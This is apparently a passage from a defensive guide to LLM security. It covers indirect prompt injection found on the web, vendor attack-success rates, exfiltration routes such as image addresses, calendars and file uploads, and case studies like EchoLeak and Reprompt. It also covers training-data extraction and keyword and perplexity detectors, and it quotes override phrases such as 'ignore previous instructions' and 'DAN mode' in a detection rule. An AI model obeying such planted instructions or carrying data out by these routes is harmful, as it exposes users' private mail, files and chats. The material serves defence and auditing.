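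In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from October 2025 and ran targeted searches of two other indexes. They confirmed 15,387 injections, about 70% of them in parts of a page that a browser never displays. More than half were in HTTP headers, the short technical fields that a server sends before the page. Others were in code comments, metadata, and the structured data that sites supply to search engines.

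Even among the instructions placed in ordinary page text, most were invisible to readers. Khodayari and colleagues loaded those pages in a browser and found 2,703 hidden injections and only 236 visible ones. The most common ways of hiding the text were matching its colour to the background, covering it with another element, positioning it outside the visible area and shrinking it. Many pages combined several of these methods.

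Hidden text is not always hostile. Marketing emails often contain a hidden line that supplies the inbox preview, and web pages contain hidden labels for blind people's screen readers. Better signs of prompt injection are that the text gives orders to an AI system and that those orders are unrelated to the user's request. A security article may quote such orders as examples, which a reviewer can usually tell from the surrounding sentences.

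The way an application prepares a page also affects the risk. Khodayari and colleagues gave 13 models 100 of the pages they had found, each in four forms, and asked for a summary. The models followed the injected instruction in 3.9% of runs with plain text (8% for small models), 1.1% with HTML, 1.1% with a snapshot of the displayed page and 0.2% with the raw server response. The researchers explain that markup shows that a passage is hidden, and without it the passage looks like any other sentence.

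The low rates for HTML and raw responses are partly misleading because these inputs were often too long for a model to process, and 20% of HTML runs and 26% of raw response runs ended in an error. Only 3.5% of snapshot runs failed, which makes snapshots the best choice of the four. An application that needs plain text should discard any content a browser would not display before removing the markup.

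### Ranking instructions and marking untrusted text

Developers try to teach models the distinction that the architecture lacks. OpenAI's version, the instruction hierarchy, ranks the developer's rules highest, followed by the operator's system prompt, the user's messages, and finally documents and tool results. The developer trains the model on conversations in which lower-ranked text conflicts with higher-ranked text, and rewards answers that follow the higher-ranked text. The training also needs conversations without a conflict, such as a pupil asking a tutoring chatbot to explain a sum in Spanish, because otherwise the model learns to ignore reasonable requests.

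Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, relays OpenAI's report that a model released in October resisted 99.99% of direct attempts to override the hierarchy and 97.13% of indirect injections. If these second-hand figures are right, the model failed about once in 10,000 direct attempts and once in 35 indirect ones. Indirect injections are probably harder to resist because the model has to read the planted text closely to do its task. The figures apply only to the attacks in OpenAI's test.

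Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reported research in November in which training on more injection attacks left agents easier to hijack. A larger collection may repeat the same attack many times. This is likely in collections gathered from the web, since Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates accounted for 95% of their injections.

Operators who cannot train a model can still mark untrusted text. The simplest method puts a document between tags and tells the model that everything inside them is data. A stronger method changes the text throughout, such as by replacing every space with an unusual character, so that the mark does not depend on a single pair of tags. David C notes that Microsoft found such techniques make injection harder, and that even plain tags can help.

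Attackers can copy the markers that an application puts around untrusted text. In 2022 Goodside proposed putting the untrusted text in quotation marks within a fixed format. Brian Mastenbrook got around this with input that looked like the end of one translation and the start of another task. Web pages now carry fake system tags for the same purpose. An application should remove its own markers from incoming text, or generate a new random marker for each request. Markers that nobody can forge make the model less likely to obey the text inside them, but it may still do so.

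### Injection rates in 2026

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, its July 2026 report on the model's tests, gives the attempts allowed and the safeguards used, and compares the model with the earlier Opus 4.8. The table shows the share of scenarios in which at least one attack succeeded, followed by the share of all attempts that succeeded. All the figures are for models with extended thinking, a setting in which the model reasons at length before it acts.

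| Test | Attempts per scenario | Opus 4.8, safeguards off | Opus 5, safeguards off | Opus 5, safeguards on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 23 of 40 (7.03%) | 13 of 40 (0.56%) | 4 of 40 (0.18%) |
| Operating a computer through its screen | 200 | 7 of 14 (7.14%) | 1 of 14 (0.54%) | 1 of 14 (0.25%) |
| Using a web browser | 10 | 81 of 129 (31.5%) | 11 of 129 (3.70%) | 0 of 129 (0%) |

Attack success rates can look very different when counted per attempt and per scenario. In the coding test with safeguards off, about 45 of 8,000 attempts against Opus 5 succeeded, or roughly 0.6%. Those successes came from 13 of the 40 scenarios, so an attacker with 200 attempts at each scenario got through in about a third of them.

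Attackers in the coding test had refined their methods on earlier models, which probably gave the new model an advantage. The safeguards also differed between tests. The coding and computer tests used probes that inspect each tool result before the model acts on it. The browser test used Anthropic's auto mode, which adds a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls.

No attack beat auto mode in the browser test's 129 scenarios, but if these are a fair sample of similar scenarios, the true share that an attacker could break might still be as high as about 2.3%. A targeted attack can also find a weakness that a standard test misses. No attack succeeded in a test that Anthropic commissioned of auto mode in Claude Code, its programming tool, but *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) reports that Rehberger later had success rates of roughly 60 to 80% on a small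 sample.

A stronger model can be less resistant to prompt injection. With safeguards off, the browser attacks succeeded in 29.7% of attempts on Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June, and in 0.93% of attempts on the smaller Sonnet 5. Auto mode reduced both rates to zero.

Prompt injections succeed much more often when attackers can make repeated attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from Gray Swan, a company that tests models by attacking them. A single strong attack worked on Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases. At least one attack worked in 33.6% of cases with ten attempts and in 63% with a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, those rates would have been 38% and more than 99%, so some scenarios were probably much harder to break than others.

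The same model can also resist prompt injection well in one setting and badly in another. According to VentureBeat, all 200 attempts against Opus 4.6 in a coding environment failed in February 2026. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the rate had reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Buyers should therefore ask for results from a setting similar to their planned application.

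Comparisons between companies need more caution. Anthropic also reports results on a test that Gray Swan built with the British and American government AI institutes and several model developers. It has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, selected because they worked across several models. Within 15 attempts, an attacker succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The rates for the smaller GPT-5.6 models, Terra and Luna, were 30.4% and 43.9%. Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards and the others through their public services, which may have included safeguards, so this difference gave Claude no obvious advantage. But the attacks were fixed in advance, and Anthropic warns that fixed sets can give a false sense of security.

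Gray Swan has since published its own comparison. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest rates of successful attack, 2.3% and 2.5% within 15 attacks. Anthropic's models were close behind. The rate was 94.3% for Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL and, according to Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*, 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Open-weight models generally did worse, although several other open-weight models had refused every single-message jailbreak in Pratap and colleagues' tests, so an operator who has tested a local model for jailbreaks still has to test it for injection.

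Gemini 4 Carbon's low rate may not hold for other kinds of task. PromptArmor says its *FrontierBreach* benchmark, which is built around long office tasks, is the only one known to have successfully attacked the model. Gray Swan's 2.5% rate contradicts this, unless PromptArmor made the claim before Gray Swan's results appeared. PromptArmor sells protection against such attacks, but its benchmark is further evidence that the best models can fail on tasks closer to real work.

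### Injections found on the web

Attackers in these tests are far more skilled than most people who plant instructions on web pages. Khodayari and colleagues sorted the 15,387 injections in their study by aim, and some had more than one.

| Apparent aim | Injections | Sites |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupting the AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Keeping personal data or copyrighted text away from AI systems | 4,093 | 1,795 |
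| Exposing automated visitors | 3,096 | 245 |
| Overriding instructions for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promoting a product, source or job applicant | 1,521 | 139 |
| Stealing data | 13 | 10 |

Most of these injections came from site owners who object to AI systems reading their pages. For example, an owner may add a line to a sign-up form that tells AI systems to include a particular word in their answers. If the word appears, the owner knows that no human filled in the form. Such text can still spoil a summary or interrupt an agent's work, but the owner isn't trying to steal from the agent's user.

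The main crawl contained injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight in every million addresses. This is a minimum, because the researchers searched for known phrases and would have missed unusual wording and other languages. The crawler would also miss instructions that a site shows only to AI visitors. Of the affected pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained an injection in that copy.

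Google reached a similar view in April 2026 after scanning the same public archive. Its researchers searched for common phrases, used Gemini to judge the intent of each match, and checked the results by hand. Most of the matches were harmless, often articles about prompt injection. The real injections included pranks, attempts to promote a business, and traps that send an AI reader to a page that never finishes loading. Only a few aimed to steal data, and these were crude. Google did not find significant numbers of attacks using the advanced methods that security researchers had published in 2025.

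Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gave no totals, so the increase may be from a small base. It also didn't scan most social media, where an attacker could reach many readers.

On 22 April the security company Forcepoint published a more alarming account, Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, which describes ten instructions found on live sites. Two were meant to obtain money, one through a $5,000 PayPal transfer and the other through a donation link. Another was meant to obtain an API key, the password that one program uses to access another. One contained a command to delete files, and one directed the agent to a site's administration page. Two were meant to make the model refuse to answer, and two promoted a website or its author. Sewani thinks the remaining one may have been a probe to find vulnerable systems.

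Four of the ten were in HTML comments, four in text hidden by the page's styling, and one in metadata. The file-deletion command was in plain view.

Sewani calls the PayPal instruction a weapon ready for use and concludes that attackers are actively exploiting the method. He shows that the texts exist but doesn't report any agent obeying one. Some look like jokes, including an instruction to write a poem about corn, another to repeat the word "cows", and a third with a label next to it that refers to "AI funnies". The request for an API key also mentions a "flag", the usual prize in hacking games. Google's description of experiments and pranks fits most of the ten better, although the PayPal text would be dangerous to an agent with a saved payment card.

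There are also signs of prompt injection being used commercially. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published *Fooling AI Agents* in March 2026. According to VPN Central's *Indirect prompt injection attacks are no longer theoretical*, the team documented 22 techniques and found what it believes is the first observed case of an injection meant to get an advertisement past an AI reviewer. Such an attack needs no access to private data, because the attacker can profit from the approval itself.

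### Whether anyone can solve it

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* makes the optimistic case, based on the zero successes in 129 browser scenarios. Attack success rates have fallen quickly, and they fell from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 with safeguards off, so the model itself improved. Developers can then add checks at different points, and Anthropic argues that an attack must defeat both the probe on incoming text and the classifier on outgoing actions. It also notes that real attackers usually don't know the details of the system, and that repeated attempts make them easier to detect.

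The sceptics base their case on how the models work. In *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (2022), Willison wrote that he knew how to beat SQL injection and many other attacks but did not know how to beat this one reliably. David C thinks a complete fix may never come, because a model has no internal boundary between instructions and data, and an attacker can rephrase an instruction in endless ways. The Decoder notes that OpenAI also conceded in December 2025 that the problem might never be fully solved.

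The two sides mostly disagree about what would count as a solution. A low success rate covers only the attacks someone has tried. It doesn't guarantee protection against new ones, as a parameterised query does against SQL injection. No current model offers that kind of guarantee, and Anthropic does not claim one for Opus 5. Adding safeguards doesn't provide one either. Two checks that each miss a tenth of attacks would together miss one in a hundred if their errors were unrelated, but an adaptive attacker will look for text that gets past both.

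Whether a low attack success rate is good enough depends on how many agents read the attacker's text and what they can do. Anthropic points out that one text on a public page can compromise any agent that reads it. In the Gray Swan test, a single attack succeeded against Opus 5 about 0.2% of the time without safeguards. If an equally strong attack reached 10,000 such agents, about 20 would follow it. That would matter little if the agents could only summarise pages, but far more if they could send mail from a company's account. David C advises developers to limit what a hijacked model can do, and to consider not using a language model if the remaining risk is too high for the system's security.

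## Finding the routes by which personal data can leak

An attacker who gets an instruction into a model's input has not yet stolen anything. The model must also have access to data worth stealing, and something must carry that data to the attacker. In June 2025, Willison named this combination the lethal trifecta. An application is open to theft when it has all of the following:

- access to private data, such as a mailbox, a customer database or past conversations
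- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker could have influenced
- a way to communicate with the outside world that could carry data to the attacker

This kind of theft requires a model that reads untrusted content, has access to personal data and can send information out. A model may follow instructions in anything it reads, so whoever can write to the untrusted content can try to make the model find the data and send it to them. If any of the three capabilities is missing, the theft fails. An assistant that reads strangers' emails but can't send anything out may give its user a false summary, but the attacker receives no data.

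Willison listed 17 products and features in which people had found this weakness, from ChatGPT in April 2023 to GitLab's Duo chatbot in 2025. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave. But a vendor can only do this for its own product. Many users now connect tools from different makers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking tools to models, and nobody may have reviewed the combination. A single tool can also meet all three conditions. GitHub's official MCP server could read private code and public issue reports, which anyone can write, and could propose code changes that leaked the private code.

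The three conditions describe theft by an outsider, but an application can also leak data to its own user. If a shop's chatbot can look up any customer's order, it may reveal one customer's address in its answer to another who asks for it. An auditor should therefore compare what the model can read with what each user is entitled to see.

### Connected accounts, memory and past chats

The first data to list is everything the application puts into the model's input and everything the model's tools could fetch. The tools can fetch whatever their account has permission to read, which may include more than the documents the application normally uses. Microsoft 365 Copilot, for example, can read any email or file that the employee using it can open. If someone shared a payroll folder with all staff by mistake, employees may never have noticed, but an assistant that searches everything they can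 open can find it.

Tools also often return more data than the task needs. According to the security company Miggo, Google's Gemini reads the titles, times, attendees and descriptions of a user's calendar events to answer questions about the schedule. When a user asks whether they have a free hour on Tuesday, the purpose of a medical appointment can therefore end up in the model's input.

Stored memory and past chats are a separate source, and they may be more sensitive than the mailbox. Luz (2026) points out in *Claudy Day*, an Oasis Security report, that people discuss health concerns, finances and relationships with Claude. A default session with no connected tools could still search those conversations. An auditor might wrongly conclude that an assistant without access to files or mail has no private data.

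Attackers can also alter stored memory, as Rehberger did with Gemini. In 2026, researchers at the security company Varonis disclosed CoSnitch, a flaw in the consumer version of Microsoft Copilot. According to the United Nations University, a web page could plant an attacker's instructions in the user's stored memory when the user asked for a summary. The instructions survived password changes, sign-outs and a switch to another device, so the usual response to a compromised account would not have worked. The user had to review and reset the memory settings to remove them.

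### Personal data in the training set

A model can also reproduce personal data from its training text, even if the application isn't connected to private accounts. Training to predict the next token mostly teaches a model general patterns, but the model can also learn a passage well enough to repeat it word for word. Researchers call this memorisation.

*Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) defines memorisation in a way that researchers can test. A string is extractable if some opening text makes it the model's most likely continuation. An extractable string is *k*-eidetic memorised if it appears in at most *k* training documents. The spelling of a common word appears in a vast number of documents, so learning it harms nobody. If a phone number appears on only one web page in the training data and the model can repeat it, then *k* =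 1.

The researchers tested GPT-2, an OpenAI model trained on 40 gigabytes of text from public web pages. They generated many samples and compared how likely GPT-2 rated each one with a reference, such as another language model's rating. A much higher rating from GPT-2 suggests that the text was in its training data. They selected 1,800 samples this way and checked them with OpenAI's help. More than 600 were word-for-word copies of training text, including one with a person's full name, postal address, email address, phone number and fax number.

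Many people had thought that large models would not memorise their training text because they did not overfit, that is, perform much better on that text than on new text. GPT-2's loss, a measure of its errors, was only about 10% lower on its training text than on new text. Carlini and colleagues showed that GPT-2 had memorised individual passages despite this small average difference.

The person's contact details were already publicly listed for a software project. Carlini and colleagues argued that repeating them elsewhere still violated the person's privacy, because it took them out of their original context. Memorised text can also leak without an attacker. The researchers found a memorised passage among 1,000 GPT-3 sample outputs that OpenAI had published.

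Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, measured the problem on a larger scale. Earlier work had shown that many models could complete about 1% of their training data when given the beginning of each passage. Attackers usually don't have that beginning, and the attack on GPT-2 had verifiably recovered only about 0.00001% of the training set. Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether the attacks were weak or researchers had been unable to check enough of the output.

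They used the older attack on nine open models whose training data is public, generating a billion tokens from each. An output counted as memorised if it contained at least 50 consecutive tokens found in the training data. They chose this threshold after comparing news articles with an older training set and finding no shared passage longer than 25 tokens, apart from quotations. Memorised text made up between 0.16% and 1.44% of each model's output, and larger models generally leaked more. The older attack had therefore worked far better than anyone had been able to verify.

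Nasr and colleagues tested gpt-3.5-turbo, a version of ChatGPT that at first seemed to leak almost nothing. They then found a prompt that made it stop answering like a chatbot and produce text resembling ordinary web pages. With this prompt, it emitted training data 150 times as often as it normally did. They spent $200 on queries, compared the output with nine terabytes of public web text and identified more than 10,000 training examples. The chatbot training had made the memorised text harder to extract but had not removed it. The researchers found the flaw on 11 July 2023, told OpenAI on 30 August and waited 90 days before publishing. The attack did not work on any other production model they tested.

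Later results suggest that this kind of extraction has become less productive. *Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting* (2025) cites a test by Nasr and colleagues on Gemini 1.5 Pro. The model drifted from its task in 44% of 3,750 outputs, but only 0.35% of the tokens in the drifting text were copies of training data. In the 2025 paper's own tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash also drifted, while GPT-5-mini kept to its task. The researchers did not try to extract training data, and they considered the attack prohibitively expensive because it yields little and the results are hard to verify.

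These studies don't measure exactly what a privacy auditor needs to know. A leaked email address is much shorter than 50 tokens, so Nasr and colleagues' count would miss it if the surrounding text differed from the original. *SoK* (2023), an overview of research on memorisation, mentions separate work on short strings such as names and email addresses. On the other hand, these attacks recover passages roughly at random, and an attacker would find it much harder to get a particular person's address.

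The mailbox and the chat history are therefore more urgent concerns for an operator who uses a vendor's general model without further training. The risk from memorised data is greater when an operator fine-tunes a model on its own customer emails or medical notes. Those records may not be public anywhere, and anyone allowed to use the model could extract them, because the model has no separate permissions for each memorised record. The auditor should ask who fine-tuned the model and on which records. If the model needs the records only to answer particular questions, the application can instead look them up when a user asks and check that user's permissions.

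### Ways out of an application

Personal data can leak without any tool that appears to send messages. When a chat window displays an image from the web, the user's browser requests it from a server using the image's full address, which can contain other text. If an attacker gets the model to put a customer's name in the address of an image on the attacker's server, the server receives the name when the browser requests the image, and the user may see only a broken image.

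A link works the same way but usually requires a click. Some messaging programs fetch a preview of every link, so the data can leak without a click.

| Channel | How data can leave | What an auditor checks |
|---|---|---|
| Images that load automatically | In the address the browser requests | Which servers the display can contact |
| Links | In the address, when someone clicks or a program fetches a preview | Whether the display turns the model's text into links; which programs preview them |
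| Web searches and page requests | In the search terms or the page's address | Whether the model can choose the terms and address freely |
| Email and chat messages | In the text, an attachment or the subject line | Who can receive them; whether the model can add a recipient |
| Shared documents and calendars | In an entry that an outsider can read | The sharing settings of every place where the model can write |
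| File uploads | In a file sent to an account that the attacker controls | Which accounts and services can receive files |
| Form fields, logs and databases | In an entry that someone else can open later | Who can read each one, including suppliers |

Praetorian, a security company quoted by The Hacker News (2026), warns that data can leak through any field, log, database entry or file that a model can write to. Its researchers extracted system prompts through assistants' form fields, and they note that restricting the chat window doesn't prevent this.

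Many applications limit outbound connections to a list of approved servers. This helps only if those servers cannot pass the data on or store it for someone else. In 2023, Writer.com allowed connections to a public hosting service that failed this test. The attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot and Claude described below used the vendors' own services. An auditor should check whether a stranger can open an account on each approved service, and whether the service will fetch another address on request.

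### Four attacks on widely used assistants

| Attack | What the attacker could reach | Channel | What the user had to do | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot | Emails and files that the employee could open | An image that loaded automatically | Ask Copilot a work question | Microsoft fixed it in May 2025 |
| Reprompt, Copilot Personal | Personal details, chat memory and other data available to Copilot | Web requests made by Copilot | Click a link | Microsoft had patched it by publication in January 2026 |
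| Gemini calendar flaw | Details of private meetings | A new calendar event that the attacker could often see | Ask Gemini about the schedule | Google mitigated it before publication in January 2026 |
| Claudy Day, Claude | Past conversations and memory | A file upload to the attacker's account with Anthropic | Open a link and press Enter | Anthropic fixed the injection; in May 2026 it was still working on the other flaws |

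#### EchoLeak

Researchers at Aim Labs found EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Copilot, in January 2025 and reported it privately to Microsoft. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how the attack worked. The attacker only had to send an employee an email. When the employee later asked Copilot about something at work, Copilot might retrieve that email along with internal documents. Hidden instructions in the email then led Copilot to put confidential details into the address of an image in its answer.

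The attack got past three safeguards: a classifier meant to detect prompt injection, a filter that removed external links from answers, and a list restricting which servers the chat window could load images from. Aim Labs called it a zero-click attack because the employee didn't have to open the email or click anything, though they did have to use Copilot.

Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case in which someone weaponised prompt injection to extract data from a production AI system. Willison (2025) regarded it as an extended version of attacks he had already seen in a dozen products. The word "weaponised" could mislead, since this was a researchers' demonstration and Microsoft said it had no evidence of real attacks. The US cybersecurity agency CISA also recorded no exploitation, according to the vulnerability database GCVE (2025).

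In the same record, Microsoft rates the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rates it 7.5. Only Microsoft judged that the flaw could affect systems beyond the vulnerable component and slightly compromise the integrity of data. Its judgement about other systems seems closer to what happened, because a flaw in the assistant exposed the mail and files around it. Neither score measures how sensitive an operator's own mailbox is.

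#### Reprompt

In the Reprompt attack, a link to Microsoft's own site carried the untrusted text as a pre-filled prompt, which Copilot ran immediately. Varonis' *Reprompt* (2026) reports that a single click let the attacker's server send Copilot a series of further instructions, each based on the information already obtained. The exchange could continue after the user closed the chat. Varonis demonstrated the theft of a username and chat memory, and said an attacker could also ask where the user lived or which files they had opened that day.

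The first request did not show what data the attacker would ask for later, so Varonis concluded that monitoring software on the user's computer would miss the theft. An auditor should therefore examine what an assistant can fetch during a whole session. Varonis advises vendors to apply their safeguards to repeated and follow-up actions as well as the first one. Varonis says that Reprompt bypassed enterprise security controls, but the attack did not affect Microsoft 365 Copilot, the enterprise product.

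#### The Gemini calendar flaw

Miggo's researchers sent a user a calendar invitation with instructions in its description. The instructions had no effect until the user asked Gemini an ordinary question about the schedule. Gemini then summarised the user's private meetings, wrote the summary into a new calendar event and gave the user a harmless answer. In many company calendars, the sender of the invitation could see the new event.

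Google already had a separate language model checking for malicious prompts, but Miggo's text resembled a reasonable user request. Miggo says the attack needed no direct user interaction, although the user did have to ask a question. Google confirmed and addressed the flaw, according to SecurityWeek's *Weaponized Invite Enabled Calendar Data Theft via Google Gemini*.

An auditor who listed only email and web access as ways for data to leave would have missed this route. A calendar contains private data, can include text written by strangers and can be used to send data out, so an assistant that can read and write a calendar may meet all three conditions with that one tool.

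#### The Claude chain

Luz describes three flaws that an attacker could combine. A pre-filled link could open a new Claude chat with instructions hidden from the user. A flaw in Anthropic's website let the attacker use an advertisement that displayed a genuine claude.com address but sent the user to the prepared chat. When the user pressed Enter, Claude could search past conversations and upload what it found to the attacker's Anthropic account. The environment where Claude runs code blocked most outside connections but allowed this one.

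Users might reasonably have thought they had checked the prompt before sending it. Oasis Security found that the attack was possible in a default session, and Luz warns that connected tools would also give an attacker access to files and other services.

#### What the cases say about real thefts

The reports by Varonis, Miggo and Luz describe their companies' own tests and name no victims. All three companies sell security products, so they have a reason to stress the danger, but the vendors of the affected products did fix or mitigate the flaws. The lack of known victims is only weak evidence that nobody was attacked, because users would notice few signs of these attacks. Researchers used similar routes against ChatGPT in attacks they named ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent.

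Fixing one flaw has not prevented similar ones. In June 2026, Varonis disclosed SearchLeak, a flaw in the search function of the enterprise Copilot. The Next Web reports that one click on a microsoft.com link could have exposed emails, calendar entries and indexed files. ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* says that Microsoft has fixed it and that there were no reports of active exploitation. It advises administrators to reassess data permissions and look for unusual connections to the image service of Bing, Microsoft's own search engine.

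CoSnitch followed in August. According to Notebookcheck, Copilot searched the victim's connected inbox, calendar and cloud drive, then sent the findings out in a web address. Sri Lanka CERT's *Microsoft Copilot Personal One-Click Data Exfiltration Vulnerability (CoSnitch)* dates Varonis's report to December 2025 and Microsoft's fix to 18 August 2026. The fix took about eight months, compared with roughly four for EchoLeak. Operators should therefore expect some routes to stay open for months after researchers find them.

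### Auditing an email assistant

Suppose the building firm adds web search to its mail assistant. The assistant can now read the firm's mail, open web pages and send messages. It also displays images in its chat window and remembers facts from past conversations. An auditor begins by listing what each function could contribute to a leak.

| Function | Private data | Untrusted text | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|
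| Reading mail | Invoices, clients' addresses, sick notes, password-reset messages | Every incoming message and attachment | None by itself |
| Searching the web and opening pages | None | Every search result and page | Search terms and page addresses |
| Sending messages | None | None | Any recipient the model can choose |
| Displaying images in answers | None | None | The address of each image |
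| Remembering past conversations | Facts that staff have mentioned | Entries saved after the model read outsiders' text | None by itself |

The auditor should check these entries against the real configuration by opening the assistant's account to see which folders it can read, and by finding the code that sends each request. The firm's mailbox also contains personal data of people who have never used the assistant, such as clients and the roofer.

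The auditor should next assess all the functions available in a conversation together, even if the assistant rarely uses two of them for the same job. An instruction that the model reads in an email stays in its input for the rest of the task, so it can influence a web search many steps later.

| Functions switched on | Private data | Untrusted text | Way out | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mail only, with answers in plain text | Yes | Yes | No | Theft by this route fails, but an attacker can still mislead the reader |
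| Web search only | Only what staff type in | Yes | Yes | Dangerous if staff paste in personal data |
| Sending messages only | Only what staff type in | No | Yes | No route for an outsider's instructions |
| Mail and web search | Yes | Yes | Yes | Dangerous |
| Mail and sending messages | Yes | Yes | Yes | Dangerous |
| Mail and displayed images | Yes | Yes | Yes | Dangerous |
| Memory and web search | Yes | Yes | Yes | Dangerous |

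An assistant that reads the mailbox has access to both private data and untrusted text, so adding any way to send data out completes the combination. Leaving memory aside, the firm can switch web search, message sending and image display on or off in eight ways. Seven of the eight settings are dangerous because at least one of these features is on. Removing the ability to send messages, the most obvious precaution, still leaves three dangerous settings.

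Some entries need a closer look. If the assistant can send messages only to colleagues, the auditor has to check whether any internal address forwards mail outside the firm or belongs to a shared mailbox that contractors can open. Even if answers appear in plain text, another program may turn a web address into a clickable link when an employee copies the answer into an email.

The auditor can test the routes without building an attack. For example, they can put an invented client with a distinctive name in a test mailbox, then openly ask the assistant to use that name in a web search, a message and an image address on a server the firm controls. If the name appears in the server's records or the recipient's inbox, that route is open. If the model declines, the route may still be open, because the model might comply with a different wording. To confirm that a route is closed, the auditor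 has to check in the code and network settings that the application would block the request even if the model made it.

The firm should repeat the audit whenever someone connects a tool, changes sharing permissions or turns on a new vendor feature. A calendar connection, for example, would give the assistant another source of text written by strangers and possibly another route for leaking data, even if the firm had already removed web search, image display and message sending.

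## Screening prompts by their wording

The detectors that need the least compute search a prompt for known phrases, measure how unusual its wording is, or alter the text slightly and check whether the model's answer changes. They do not try to work out what the prompt is asking for. Each method relies on an assumption about what an attack looks like, and usually misses attacks that don't fit it.

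### Keyword rules

Many companies collect their programs' logs in a security information and event management (SIEM) system, which raises an alert when an entry matches a rule. Maiorano (2026), in *From Attack Simulation to SIEM Rule*, published a rule for prompts in Sigma, a format that works with several such systems. The rule matches any prompt that contains one of six strings: "DAN mode", "developer mode", "jailbreak", "ignore previous instructions", "grandmother" or a marker that opens a turn in some chat formats. "Grandmother" is there to catch jailbreaks that use a sentimental family story.

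The rule's notes list security testers and researchers discussing the history of jailbreaks as likely causes of false alarms. Pupils using the school's tutor would cause others, for example by writing about a grandmother or asking how to turn on developer mode on a phone. The rule searches logs, so the alert may come after the model has answered. An operator could use the same list to block prompts, but then every false alarm would leave a pupil without an answer.

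Maiorano first tried a keyword-only version of the rule on 50 requests from AdvBench, a public collection of harmful requests, and it matched none. These are direct requests for things like malware and contain no jailbreak wording, so the result doesn't show how well the rule finds persona prompts. Maiorano then added 19 terms such as "phishing" and patterns that match a verb like "create" followed by a harmful object. The extended rule matched 30 of the 50 requests in a simple test program but 15 in a real log system. On a second collection, HarmBench, it matched 7 of 50.

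In the real system, the extended rule also flagged 2 of 26 harmless prompts (7.7%). With so few prompts, the true rate could be between about 2% and 24%. A prototype had flagged a question about the history of computer viruses and a request to explain phishing for staff training.

The drop from 30 matches to 15 came from technical faults that produced no error message. The log system did not accept the symbol that marks the edge of a word, so a rule containing it matched nothing, even in a prompt containing "DAN mode". After Maiorano removed the symbol, the search was still case-sensitive and missed phrases with different capitals. Eight rules for ordinary web attacks stopped matching anything, which gave them a false-positive rate of 0%. After installing a rule, an operator should send a test prompt containing each phrase through the application and confirm that the alert appears.

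Rewording easily defeats keyword rules. In *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?*, Maiorano (2026) tested a filter with eight patterns, including DAN and developer mode. The filter stopped all six jailbreaks in a small test set, but only 4 of 20 in a broader set and 5 of 100 paraphrases of those 20. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the paraphrases, with instructions to keep the aim and avoid the trigger words, as any attacker who knew the list would. The test measured only what the filter blocked, so some of the paraphrases might have failed against a real model. Shen and colleagues likewise found that rewording got around OpenAI's 2023 safeguard.

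Maiorano also placed the filter in front of a real Gemini model and found the same block rates. The test counted a response as a refusal only if it contained the filter's stock phrase, so it probably missed any refusals that Gemini worded differently. The matching rates are therefore weak evidence that Gemini's own training added nothing. In an earlier run, a test application with no wording filter appeared to block nearly every prompt because its limit of five requests a second was rejecting the test traffic.

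### Perplexity filters

A perplexity filter flags a prompt when its perplexity, as computed by a reference language model, exceeds a threshold. For a text of *n* tokens, *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, the perplexity is:

PPL = exp[ −(1/n) · Σₜ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) ]

An equivalent way to calculate perplexity is to multiply the tokens' probabilities together, invert the result and take the *n*th root, where *n* is the number of tokens. Suppose the reference model gives four tokens of an ordinary sentence probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Their product is 1/256, and the fourth root of 256 is 4, so the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. Four tokens of gibberish might have probabilities of 1/1,000, 1/2,000, 1/1,000 and 1/8,000, which gives a perplexity of 2,000.

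In *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, Alon and Kamfonas (2023) applied perplexity to machine-optimised attack strings. According to Pratap and colleagues, the best threshold against GCG strings was near 1,000. Alon and Kamfonas reduced false alarms with a small classifier that also used prompt length, and they acknowledged that the method fails on jailbreaks written by people.

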